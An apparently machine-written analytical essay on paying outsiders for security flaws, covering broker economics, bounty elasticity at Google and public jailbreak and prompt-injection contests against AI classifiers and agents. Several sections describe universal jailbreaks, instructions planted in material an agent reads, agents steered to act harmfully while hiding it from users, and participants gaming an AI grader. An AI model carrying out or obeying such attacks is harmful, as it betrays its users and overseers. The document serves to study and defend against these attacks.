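Insurers have a reason to charge careless companies more, though they don't buy flaws themselves. A premium reflects the size of the likely damage as well as the chance of an attack, so it is only a rough measure of how hard a product is to break. Insurers of AI products would also have to worry about a single jailbreak that worked on many customers' systems, because the claims would all arrive together.

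Brokers give finders a regular customer with the skill to judge what they bring, but a broker's interests may conflict with everyone else's.

### When a broker makes users worse off

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models a broker that pays a finder for a flaw and warns its subscribers, who can then protect themselves. The paper compares this broker with CERT, a public body that pays finders nothing and warns everyone for free.

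The broker sets its fee to maximize profit. In the model, only the third of users with the most to lose subscribe at that fee, and the rest get no warning. The subscribers account for about 70% of the potential damage.

The broker can also profit by leaking the flaw to the public after its subscribers are safe. Suppose an honest finder has a 40% chance of discovering a flaw during a product's life and a hacker has a 50% chance, with each equally likely to find it at any point. The finder will be first 30% of the time, and in a third of those cases the hacker would have discovered the flaw later. If the broker keeps quiet, a subscription therefore has a 10% chance of preventing an attack, and a user who would lose $9,000 should pay up to $900 for it. If the broker leaks every flaw it buys, that chance rises to 30%, and the same user should pay up to $2,700. The subscription is worth three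 times as much because the leak puts non-subscribers at greater risk.

Kannan and Telang find that a broker free to leak almost always leaves users worse off than CERT does. This can happen even when nobody volunteers flaws to CERT. A broker that doesn't leak is better for users than CERT if volunteers are rare, but worse if they are common, because it charges users for warnings they could have had for free. The best arrangement in the model is a public body that pays finders and warns everyone.

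The model covers only one flaw, so the broker has no reputation to lose. Kannan and Telang don't show that any real broker leaked flaws to raise its fees, though they point out that the law at the time wouldn't have punished one for doing so. A broker of jailbreaks could face a milder form of the same temptation. If it sells warnings or filters to companies that build products on somebody else's AI model, it earns less once that model's developer fixes the jailbreak for everybody, so it may prefer to tell the developer late.

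### Whether attackers made less use of brokered flaws

Ransbotham (2008), in *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, looked for signs of such harm in software. He used alerts from 2006 and 2007 that the security company SecureWorks collected from devices guarding its clients' networks. He compared flaws disclosed through two brokers, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, with flaws disclosed in other ways. Attackers had exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws for which he had full data.

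| Outcome | Brokered flaws compared with others | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of exploitation over the whole period | 27% lower | Not statistically significant |
| Risk in the first month after disclosure | 55% lower | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Risk in the first week | 73% lower | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Daily number of alerts per flaw | About 28% lower | Significant at the 1% level |

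Attackers exploited only 39 flaws within the first week, so a few cases either way could change the first-week result considerably. The fall in alerts is better supported. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008), an abstract, likewise concluded that brokers delayed exploitation and reduced the number of alerts without making exploitation less likely overall. The final version of the study, from 2012, concluded that brokers also reduced the risk of exploitation.

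These results count against the idea that brokers made things much worse, but they don't prove that paying for flaws made anyone safer. The brokers chose which flaws to buy, and Ransbotham found that those flaws differed from the rest in several ways, such as how often an attacker could use them over a network. He adjusted for the differences he could measure, but there may have been others. He also suggested that the brokers' secrecy may have done more good than their payments, since fewer people learned the details. If so, a company could get much of the benefit by keeping reports confidential, whatever it pays for them.

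### What rival buyers pay

The best evidence on criminal prices concerns software. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) uses data from inside a prominent Russian cybercrime market. Exploit prices there ranged from $150 to $8,000 and were as high as or higher than in comparable legal markets. Expensive exploits were less likely to be used on a large scale. A company that raises the price criminals pay for flaws in its systems may therefore reduce attacks even if it can't stop every sale.

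Other figures are less reliable. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) relayed a security researcher's report that Russian hackers had sold an exploit for a Windows flaw to anyone with $4,000. *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, from the security company Trend Micro, reports that exploits for unpatched flaws typically cost more than $5,000 and that the price falls steeply once a patch exists. It draws on two years of posts in which criminals offered or requested exploits. Such posts show what sellers ask and what buyers hope to pay, which may differ from what anyone paid.

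None of these prices is for a flaw in an AI model. 0DIN's rewards for AI flaws vary from case to case, so a finder can't tell in advance whether 0DIN would pay more than a developer. An asking price for a jailbreak on a criminal forum would be even less informative, because the jailbreak may no longer work and the buyer can't check before paying.

Criminals would probably pay less for many jailbreaks than for good software exploits. An exploit can get an attacker into a particular victim's computer, while a jailbreak only gets him a model's help, and he may be able to get similar help from an open-weight model whose protections he has removed. The Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, should have been worth very little for writing exploit code that weaker models could also write. Prompt injections are more like software exploits because they can give an attacker access to someone else's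 emails or files, so brokers who sell to spies and police forces would probably be more interested in them than in jailbreaks.

In software, buyers who want to exploit flaws can often outbid those who want to fix them, according to HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*. In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer proposed that the US government should buy every flaw at six-figure prices and pass it to the affected company. He acknowledged that this would work only if flaws were scarce. Jailbreaks may not be scarce, since 0DIN reported having eleven for Fable 5 alone. A developer that tried to outbid everyone for each new jailbreak could spend a great deal and still find more for sale.

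Many finders don't want to sell. Ruohonen and Allodi studied Open Bug Bounty, a platform that pays no rewards itself, and found it had handled nearly 160,000 flaws in websites between 2015 and late 2017. Most of the flaws on such platforms are minor, and Ruohonen and Allodi think the lack of payment encourages quantity over quality. Public credit can help a finder get a job, and people also take part for enjoyment and the approval of their peers.

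Someone who posts a jailbreak online gets attention immediately and doesn't have to find or trust a buyer. The developer gets the jailbreak for free, but so do attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that fully disclosing software flaws to the public led to faster and more widespread attacks than limited disclosure did. Paying for a jailbreak may therefore be worthwhile even if the developer would have seen it on social media a day later, as long as paying gives it enough time to prepare a fix.

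### Jailbreak prices as a measure of security

Schechter called the going price of a new flaw the "market price of vulnerability" and hoped that customers would use it to judge products. The price of a jailbreak, however, doesn't necessarily show how secure a model is.

A jailbreak may be just text, which costs nothing to copy. Suppose one takes $30,000 worth of work to find, and the finder sells it to 100 people for $400 each. The $400 is a fair measure of what an attacker must pay to break the model that day, but it is almost no guide to the cost of finding another jailbreak after the developer has blocked this one. The $4,000 price of the Windows exploit has the same limitation, since the sellers would supply anyone who paid.

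The price of a jailbreak that works on several models reflects its value against all of them. A buyer might pay $40,000 for one that works on four models but only $10,000 for one that works on a single model. The higher price doesn't show that any of the four is more secure. A finder who can collect a bounty from each of four developers may accept less from each, so a quick claim on a small reward doesn't prove that a model is weak.

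Updates can lower the price of a jailbreak while making the model safer, whereas a price that tracked safety would rise. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a guide adapted from a talk by Dowd, treats how long a buyer can keep an exploit working as part of what he pays for. Suppose a jailbreak is worth $1,000 a week to a criminal. If there is a 10% chance each week that the developer will block it, it should last about ten weeks and be worth $10,000. If the developer improves its monitoring and the chance rises to 50%, the jailbreak should last two weeks and be worth $2,000, which is 80% less. If finding a jailbreak costs more than $2,000, nobody will search for one to sell, so there will be no price to observe.

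The price also falls when other tools catch up with the protected model, even if the developer's protections are exactly as strong as before.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by running a controlled version of Schechter's comparison. It would offer the same testers the same rising reward for jailbreaking each of two models, using the same list of forbidden requests. Testers would have to find a new method for each model, and the developer would publish the hours they spent. If they kept breaking one model for $5,000 but left a $50,000 reward for the other unclaimed, that would be good evidence that the second was harder for those testers to break in that period. A customer would still have to ask whether the attackers he worries about are more skilled than the testers, and the developer would need to repeat the comparison after each major update.

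## How many more flaws higher rewards buy

The elasticity of supply measures how strongly sellers respond to a change in price. For a bug bounty, it is the percentage change in the number of flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. If a company raises its reward by 100% and receives 20% more flaws, the elasticity is 0.2. A company that knew its elasticity could work out in advance what each additional flaw would cost. The best estimates come from a large increase in Google's rewards for software flaws.

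### Google's increase of July 2024

Google runs separate bounties for different groups of products. In July 2024 it raised the rewards in the programme that covers sites such as google.com and youtube.com. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010 in the first substantial change since 2013. Rewards for flaws in the least important applications stayed the same.

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, used the company's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July to December 2024. They counted only distinct flaws that Google's reviewers had accepted as vulnerabilities, so duplicates and worthless reports don't inflate the figures. They also left out flaws found through grants and special events, many of which Google aims at its best researchers.

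The reported total is 957 flaws from 487 researchers, although the monthly averages add up to 927. The comparison group was two Google programmes whose rewards did not change, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. Together they received reports of 367 flaws.

In the programme with higher rewards, the number of flaws rose 37%, from 35.4 a month to 48.3. It rose 11% in the two programmes whose rewards did not change. Google's average payment per flaw in the programme with higher rewards rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, so the elasticity of flaws with respect to payment was about 0.21.

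That figure is less reliable than it looks, because average pay depends on which flaws are reported as well as on the published rewards. Average pay rose by 76% even in the programmes where Google left rewards unchanged. If a similar rise would have happened anyway in the main programme, the new rewards explain less of the 177% increase in average pay there. Relative to the unchanged programmes, the number of flaws rose by about 23% and average pay by about 57%, which would make the elasticity 0.4. This correction is rough because so few flaws were reported in the unchanged programmes.

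### Whether the reward caused the rise

A before-and-after comparison can mistake an existing trend for an effect of the reward. If the number of flaws a programme received rose by one every month for two years, regardless of what it paid, its monthly average would be 12 higher in the last six months than in the first 18, which is close to Google's rise of 13.

Wang and colleagues therefore also used a discontinuity design. They fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from then on. If the reward had an immediate effect, the second line should start higher than the first ends. They estimated a jump of about 10 flaws a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more, so there may have been no jump.

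This method suits a sudden effect, but a researcher who starts looking in July may not find anything until October. So they also tested whether the trend changed direction in July, which would fit a gradual build-up of effort. That result was inconclusive too. Another test showed that two separate lines fit the counts much better than a single line, but it can't separate the effect of the new rewards from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

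In October 2024 Google moved its Cloud products, which had accounted for roughly 40% of the programme's flaws, into a separate bounty with similar rewards and a new announcement. Wang and colleagues kept the two programmes together in their main analysis, but when they removed all Cloud flaws, the overall rise disappeared. They suggest that the Cloud announcement may have produced some of the original rise, or that a large grant in December drew top researchers away from the rest of the programme. Either way, the evidence that higher rewards brought Google more flaws in total is weak.

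### The most valuable flaws

The evidence is better for the flaws Google most wanted, which Wang and colleagues identified in three ways. Tier is the importance of the affected system, severity is how bad the attack is, and merit marks reports that reviewers thought exceptionally good.

| Kind of flaw | Flaws a month, before and after | Rise in average pay | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
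| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Most sensitive targets | 0.3 → 3.3 | About 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

In the discontinuity design, only flaws in the most sensitive targets had a statistically significant jump, of 2.3 a month. Wang and colleagues consider this their closest thing to causal evidence. The rises in these flaws and in high-merit reports remained after Cloud flaws were removed, and the unchanged programmes had no significant rise in either.

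The elasticity of 7.24 is still too imprecise to base a budget on. The monthly rates imply about six such flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. Two or three more in the earlier period would have lowered the estimate substantially, which is why the interval is so wide.

The choice of formula matters as well when changes are this large. Going from 0.3 to 3.3 is a rise of about 900%, but going back is a fall of only 90%. On a logarithmic scale, which treats rises and falls alike, the elasticity is about 2.9 for the most sensitive targets, 1.2 for high-merit reports and 0.4 for high-severity flaws. The order stays the same, but the gaps are much smaller.

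Part of the jump could also come from relabelling. The top group in Google's old reward table was for applications that let an attacker take over a Google account, while the new one covers "Tier 0" domains and flaws with global impact. If reviewers put flaws in the top group that they would previously have placed lower, the number there would rise even if researchers found the same flaws as before.

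The share of flaws in ordinary Google applications fell from about 29% to 14%, even though many rewards for those had also risen. Relabelling could explain this, but so could researchers moving to more sensitive targets, the explanation Wang and colleagues lean towards. Google would presumably welcome such a move, since medium-value flaws take staff time to process.

### Veterans and a few productive newcomers

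The number of researchers submitting a first report each month stayed about the same after rewards increased, and most newcomers never find a real flaw.

The best newcomers found more flaws after rewards increased. Wang and colleagues counted the flaws each newcomer found in their first six months. Those who joined after the increase included a small group who found far more than earlier newcomers typically had, so the result doesn't rest on one exceptional person. None of the most productive newcomers had come from Google's other programmes, although a few of those who found high-value flaws had.

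Researchers who already took part also found more high-merit flaws and more flaws in the most sensitive targets. They presumably could have found these flaws earlier, and the higher rewards made the extra work worthwhile.

Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing researchers into professionals, who treat the work as a serious source of income, and people who come across a flaw while using a product. The second group needs a reward large enough to justify writing a report, but raising it further makes little difference to them. Gal-Or and colleagues' model makes a similar distinction between experts and non-experts. This would explain why higher rewards had a weak effect on the total number of flaws reported but a strong effect on the number of the hardest ones. However, Wang and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and the data don't record who was a professional.

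It is also unclear whether the productive newcomers were new to bounty work or had left another company's programme. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of Google's main competitors changed its rewards much during those six months, so Google became more attractive relative to all of them. If Google drew people away from other bounties, other companies lost some of the work that it gained.

### What each additional flaw cost

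Based on the averages that Wang and colleagues report, Google paid about $16,800 for each additional high-merit flaw after it raised its rewards. Before the increase, it received 1.5 such flaws a month at an average of $5,064 each, or about $7,600 a month. Afterwards it received 4.67 a month at an average of $13,017 each, or about $60,700 a month. It therefore spent about $53,100 more a month for 3.17 more flaws.

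This is more than the new average reward because Google also pays the higher rate on the 1.5 flaws a month that it would have received anyway. In general,

cost of each additional flaw = new reward + (old reward ÷ elasticity)

The last term is about $3,800 for high-merit flaws and about $9,600 for flaws of high or critical severity. It is larger for the second group because many more of those flaws were already coming in and the increase in rewards raised their number by a smaller proportion. Each additional flaw of high or critical severity cost Google about $17,100, more than twice the new average payment of $7,558. An additional high-merit flaw cost nearly the same, although Google's average payment for high-merit flaws was much higher.

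A severe flaw can also come with an excellent report, so the two groups overlap and their sums can't be added together. Both sums are also right only if the new rewards caused the whole rise. If half of the additional high-merit flaws would have been reported anyway, the rest cost about $28,500 each. Neither sum includes the time Google's staff spent reading reports and fixing flaws.

A company can keep this cost down by raising rewards only where it receives few reports. Google was receiving a report of a flaw in its most sensitive targets only about once every three months, so it had very few reports to overpay for. A company that doubles every reward will spend much of the extra money on reports it would have received anyway.

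Whether $16,800 is a good price depends on what would have happened to the flaw otherwise. Wang and colleagues don't know how many of the additional flaws Google's own engineers would have found. A count of flaws also can't show whether any finder would have misused what he found, so it misses the benefit Zhou and Hui call attack diversion. If one of the 20 finders in the most sensitive targets would otherwise have sold his flaw to criminals, that report might have been worth more than all the others.

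### Earlier studies of software bounties

Earlier researchers had no single large increase to study, so they mostly compared programmes that paid different amounts. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. Google's rewards varied, with a low average and a high maximum, while Mozilla's were fixed.

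Mozilla paid about $3,000 per flaw in Firefox, against Google's $1,160 in Chrome, and received fewer than half as many. The browsers differed in design, and Firefox had far more flaws of critical severity, so the comparison doesn't show that paying more puts researchers off. The chance of a very large reward may have attracted people to Chrome, but two programmes are too few to separate that effect from the other differences.

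Finifter and colleagues thought both bounties were good value. According to Network Computing, they put the cost at $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, against about $500 a day for one developer on a browser security team. For roughly that price, outsiders supplied 28% of the flaws that Google patched and listed in Chrome's security advisories, and 24% of those in Firefox's. But these are average costs, and a bounty can be good value overall even when raising its rewards further is not, because the value comes largely from cheap flaws that outsiders would report without the increase.

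In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) made what they describe as the first academic estimate of elasticity. Ng worked at HackerOne, and they used the platform's private records from August 2014 to January 2020, which contained over 3,800 monthly counts of the valid reports each programme received. They put the elasticity at between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, which received four valid reports a month. In their regressions, doubling the average reward brought about half a report more a month.

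They took this as good news for small companies, which can attract researchers without paying much. They also thought the estimate was probably too low, because they couldn't account for each flaw's severity. Severe flaws earn more but are harder to find, so a month with one severe flaw has a high average payment and a low count, which makes higher rewards look ineffective in the data.

Managers at HackerOne said that beginners hardly respond to the size of the reward because they want experience and exposure, whereas the best researchers have other offers and respond more. Wang and colleagues later found much the same pattern at Google.

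Sridhar and Ng also describe earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who used public data from HackerOne and from Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. Zhao and colleagues found that programmes with higher rewards received more reports, and that reports to many programmes declined over time. The link with rewards is only a correlation. A company that pays well may also be famous or have a large system with more flaws to find.

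*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Programmes with higher average rewards received more reports, but the link disappeared once the regression accounted for each programme's normal level of reports. Because the study used one average reward per programme for the whole period, it couldn't show what happens when a company changes its rewards.

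Their main subject was how researchers move between programmes. They found that each new programme launched in a given month reduced the reports an existing one received by about 1.2. Researchers also find most of a programme's flaws early. On their fitted curve, the rate of discovery at ten weeks is about 40% of the rate at one week. Later flaws pay more on average, but an individual researcher's chance of finding another falls faster than the pay rises, so it makes sense to switch to a new programme.

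Sridhar and Ng studied more programmes, including private ones, and found no significant effect of new programmes on old ones. They argue that Maillart and colleagues' result may be biased, since companies are more likely to join a platform when its existing programmes are doing well. To get around this, they used news of data breaches elsewhere to predict how many companies would join. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect. New programmes may also draw fewer researchers away from old ones when a platform recruits researchers as fast as it recruits companies, and HackerOne was growing quickly.

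### Why the estimates differ

The studies conflict less than the elasticities of 0.1 and 7.24 suggest. For all flaws together, Wang and colleagues' estimate of 0.21 is almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's. Wang and colleagues find high elasticities only when they separate out the rarest flaws, which Sridhar and Ng could not do. A few more excellent reports barely change a total that includes dozens of ordinary ones.

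The programmes also offered very different rewards. The median in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367, and the typical company was not one that professionals would study for months. Doubling the reward to $734 won't persuade a leading researcher to do so, but raising a reward from $31,337 to $101,010 might. Elasticity can therefore vary between programmes, and there is no reason to expect a small change at a small company to have the same effect as a large, well-publicised change at Google.

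Both teams measured what companies paid rather than what they had offered. Researchers choose where to work based on the offer, but few receive the maximum, and the average payment depends on what they then find. A company considering an increase would ideally know how the number of flaws found changes with the published reward for each type of flaw.

### What carries over to AI

All of these estimates come from bounties for software flaws, so they apply most directly to the ordinary security flaws that AI companies pay for. In November 2026, OpenAI roughly quadrupled its lower rewards and left its top base reward unchanged, the opposite of Google's approach. If the number of high-severity flaws reported to OpenAI responds to rewards as it did at Google, with an elasticity of 0.24, quadrupling the reward would bring in about 70% more of them for nearly seven times the money. OpenAI may have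 had other reasons for the increase, such as keeping good researchers, and its old rewards may have been too low to interest professionals.

The comparison with Google is less close for jailbreaks, because many of the people who responded to its reward increase already knew its systems well. A chemist or biologist who could test a model's protections properly may never have attacked a model before, and she can't learn that skill in six months just because the reward is larger.

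More researchers are learning to test AI systems. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, 58% of the researchers surveyed had trained in AI security and 41% were testing AI systems as part of their work. HackerOne also counted 1,121 programmes that either included AI in their scope or had received a valid report of an AI flaw. A larger pool of skilled researchers should increase the number of extra flaws a company learns about when it raises its rewards, but competition from more programmes should reduce it.

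Competition between companies for researchers' time may matter less for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A researcher who spends a month on Google's log-in system learns little about other companies' systems. But one jailbreak may work on several models, so a higher reward at one company could also increase the number of jailbreaks reported to the others.

Google's six months are too short to show whether the response lasts. Wang and colleagues report that total flaws kept rising in 2025, but that high-merit flaws and those in the most sensitive targets tapered off later in the year. Perhaps researchers had already found the easier ones. AI companies often replace their models, which gives researchers something new to attack and may make the response last longer. Maillart and colleagues recommend temporarily raising rewards to draw attention to a major update, and OpenAI's short campaigns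 for new features are similar.

By 2025, the effect of Google's increase was hard to isolate from other changes. Several companies had raised their rewards, and more researchers were using AI tools to search for flaws and write reports. Google had also added AI products to its abuse programme, one of the two programmes with unchanged rewards in the original comparison. Those products accounted for most of that programme's additional high-merit flaws in 2025. Giving researchers a new kind of target can therefore also bring in good flaws without a general rise in rewards.

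The cost of expanding a jailbreak bounty depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose a company buys ten universal jailbreaks a year at $25,000 each and doubles the reward. With an elasticity of 0.2, it would receive 12, and each of the two additional jailbreaks would cost $175,000, including the extra paid for the original ten. With an elasticity of 1.3, it would receive 23, and the additional ones would cost about $69,000 each. Universal jailbreaks are rare and difficult, like the flaws that responded most at Google, which is a reason to expect an elasticity nearer 1.3. But people who jailbreak models for fun or attention may respond to money as weakly as the beginners on HackerOne.

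## What paid attacks on AI models have found

Anthropic has paid outsiders several times to look for universal jailbreaks of its classifiers and has published the results in some detail. In each test, it gave participants a list of forbidden questions, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, and asked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. Other organisations have run prize contests, some with thousands of participants, mainly to find prompt injections.

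### A private bounty and a public demonstration

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty that Anthropic ran on HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applications, using an AI model to score applicants for effort, skill and ethics. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers guarding the model blocked at least three. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions they got the model to answer. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

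No participant got answers to all ten questions. Participants filed 113 reports, and Anthropic analysed 85 after removing invalid, off-topic and superseded ones. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports.

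Even the best reports were weaker than their scores suggested. An AI grader gave points for particular facts and keywords, and participants learned to score well with long or loosely related answers that would have been little use to anyone building a weapon. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grader rather than defeated the classifiers.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it relied on a software error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error was still worth finding, because the same error in a released product would have helped real attackers.

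The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious one, near the low end of this range. The estimate comes from usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports of their hours, which may be exaggerated. The prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a commercial product.

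In February 2025 Anthropic put a model with safeguards online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 got past the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried and failed.

Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants, including a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because he had to feed the model parts of one answer and rework the method for some other questions. The other two entrants got past all eight questions without a universal method. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

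Anthropic's later accounts blur the private bounty with the public demonstration. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty for the original classifiers in which participants found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak in the private bounty, so this is almost certainly the public demonstration, which offered prizes from its third day.

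The demonstration's success doesn't prove that an open crowd is better than an invited one, because too much else differed. The demonstration probably used improved classifiers that blocked far fewer harmless requests. Its participants could also check each answer immediately with an automated grader, whereas participants in the private bounty got one retry per report for most of the program. Real attackers have no such grader and would have to test an answer by following its instructions. It is also unclear how much the prizes helped. The winners finished several days after Anthropic announced the prizes, but they had also had those extra days to work.

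### Four later systems

Anthropic then ran bounties against four more classifier systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column below counts the jailbreaks that got answers this detailed to all eight.

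| System | How it screens | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Checks requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production | As two-stage, but also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

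The production system has the best record, with one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries, compared with one in about 53,000 for the last generation. But these rates are based on few jailbreaks. If the production system were as weak as the last generation, a test of this size would find 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. It would find no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. The results don't distinguish the production system from the two-stage one at all.

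That calculation treats every query as equally dangerous, which probably underrates the newer systems. For the two-stage and production tests, Anthropic raised the top reward, paid more for universal methods and less for narrow ones, and showed participants sample questions with their marking schemes. Those participants were presumably better prepared, so their low count is slightly stronger evidence for the newer systems than it appears.

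### What a prize that nobody wins shows

No participant in the bounty on the two-stage system found a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore end without a winner even when experts can find a universal jailbreak.

How much an unclaimed prize does show depends first on how long people searched. Suppose participants find a universal jailbreak once every T hours on average, and they search for H hours in total. If every hour has the same chance of success,

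chance of no winner = e^(−H/T)

The test of the production system took about 1,736 hours and ended without a winner. If finding a jailbreak took 1,000 hours on average, a test of that length would have no winner 18% of the time, so the result is quite compatible with that average. If the average were 579 hours, the chance would fall to 5%, the usual cut-off in statistics. As a rule of thumb, a test with no winner rules out, at that cut-off, any average shorter than a third of the hours spent.

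The attackers' skill matters just as much as the number of hours they spent. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with over 200 players in which about a third solved every challenge and many solved very few. If some attackers could never have found a universal jailbreak, the company learns nothing from their hours about how well its classifiers would hold up against people who could. The table adjusts the 1,736 hours for the possibility that only some of them came from people with enough skill. The last column takes the fastest rate of discovery that the test can't rule out and applies it to five skilled attackers working a 40-hour week.

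| Share of hours from skilled people | Skilled hours | Fastest rate not ruled out | Five attackers' chance in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,736 | One per 579 hours | Up to 29% |
| A third | 579 | One per 193 hours | Up to 65% |
| A tenth | 174 | One per 58 hours | Up to 97% |

With the same unclaimed prize and number of hours, the upper limit on the attackers' chance could be 29% or 97%, depending on a share that companies don't usually publish. The true chance could be close to zero in every row.

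The formula also leaves out learning. Someone who has spent 90 hours studying a classifier is more likely to break it in the next ten than a newcomer is in their first ten. The person who found the universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier reported spending 100 hours on it. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each in the first private bounty and about 11 in the public demonstration. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of accumulated knowledge, 170 people who each give up after ten hours will never find it, even though they spend 1,700 hours in total.

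The figures for discovery time cover only people who succeeded, so they understate how long an attacker should expect to spend finding a jailbreak. The four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system took their finders an average of 27 hours, but many others also tried and found nothing.

Participants may also stop early. In the first bounty, an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's answer earned as much as a complete one, so the reward gave participants no reason to add more. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with a stronger incentive might have found more powerful attacks. Anthropic later added 5% to the reward for each answer with at least 75% of the detail.

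A company can make an unclaimed prize more informative by publishing the near misses. In the first bounty, the best participant combined several methods and got six fully detailed answers out of ten. That is better evidence for the classifiers than the fact that nobody won, because it shows that people made real progress and then got stuck. If every participant had scored zero, readers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were strong or the participants were unskilled.

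### Prize contests

Learn Prompting, which runs courses on using AI, held an early contest called HackAPrompt. More than 3,000 people submitted over 600,000 prompts meant to make chatbots ignore their instructions. The contest was held partly to collect examples that anyone could study. Schulhoff reports in *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* that the organisers released the submissions as an anonymised dataset and published a paper about them in 2023.

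OpenAI sponsored the second edition. Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* lists a $50,000 pool for jailbreaks concerning weapons and explosives and a $60,000 pool that included attacks on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser). Schulhoff had earlier advertised $500,000, so costs are better calculated from what organisers paid than from what they first announced.

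*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. In one, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed in every kind of scenario. Instructions planted in material the agent read worked in 27% of sessions, while attacks typed directly into the chat worked in 6%.

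Gray Swan later ran a three-week contest for prompt injections alone, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

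The participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack, they knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off any separate filters. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often a finished product will fail.

Microsoft ran LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack an AI email assistant, from December 2024 to February 2025. It offered $10,000 and drew 370,724 submissions from 621 people in 224 teams, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Participants attacked specific defences, so the results can help a developer choose between them. The AI Village at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, has held similar events. Dziemian and colleagues list these among the contests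 that have together produced millions of attacks on models.

Such contests have become routine. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its prompt injection contest five times between the start of 2026 and August. Singapore's government held a contest in 2026 in which participants tried to make simulated apps leak data, sometimes in regional languages. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far in October, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants attack agents set up the way companies sell them, which should make the success rates more realistic.

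### Why 62,000 successes are not 62,000 flaws

In the 2025 agent contest, participants broke each of the 968 combinations of 22 models and 44 scenarios about 64 times on average. Many of those successes repeated a trick that had already worked. The prizes encouraged this, because part of the money depended on how many successes a participant had.

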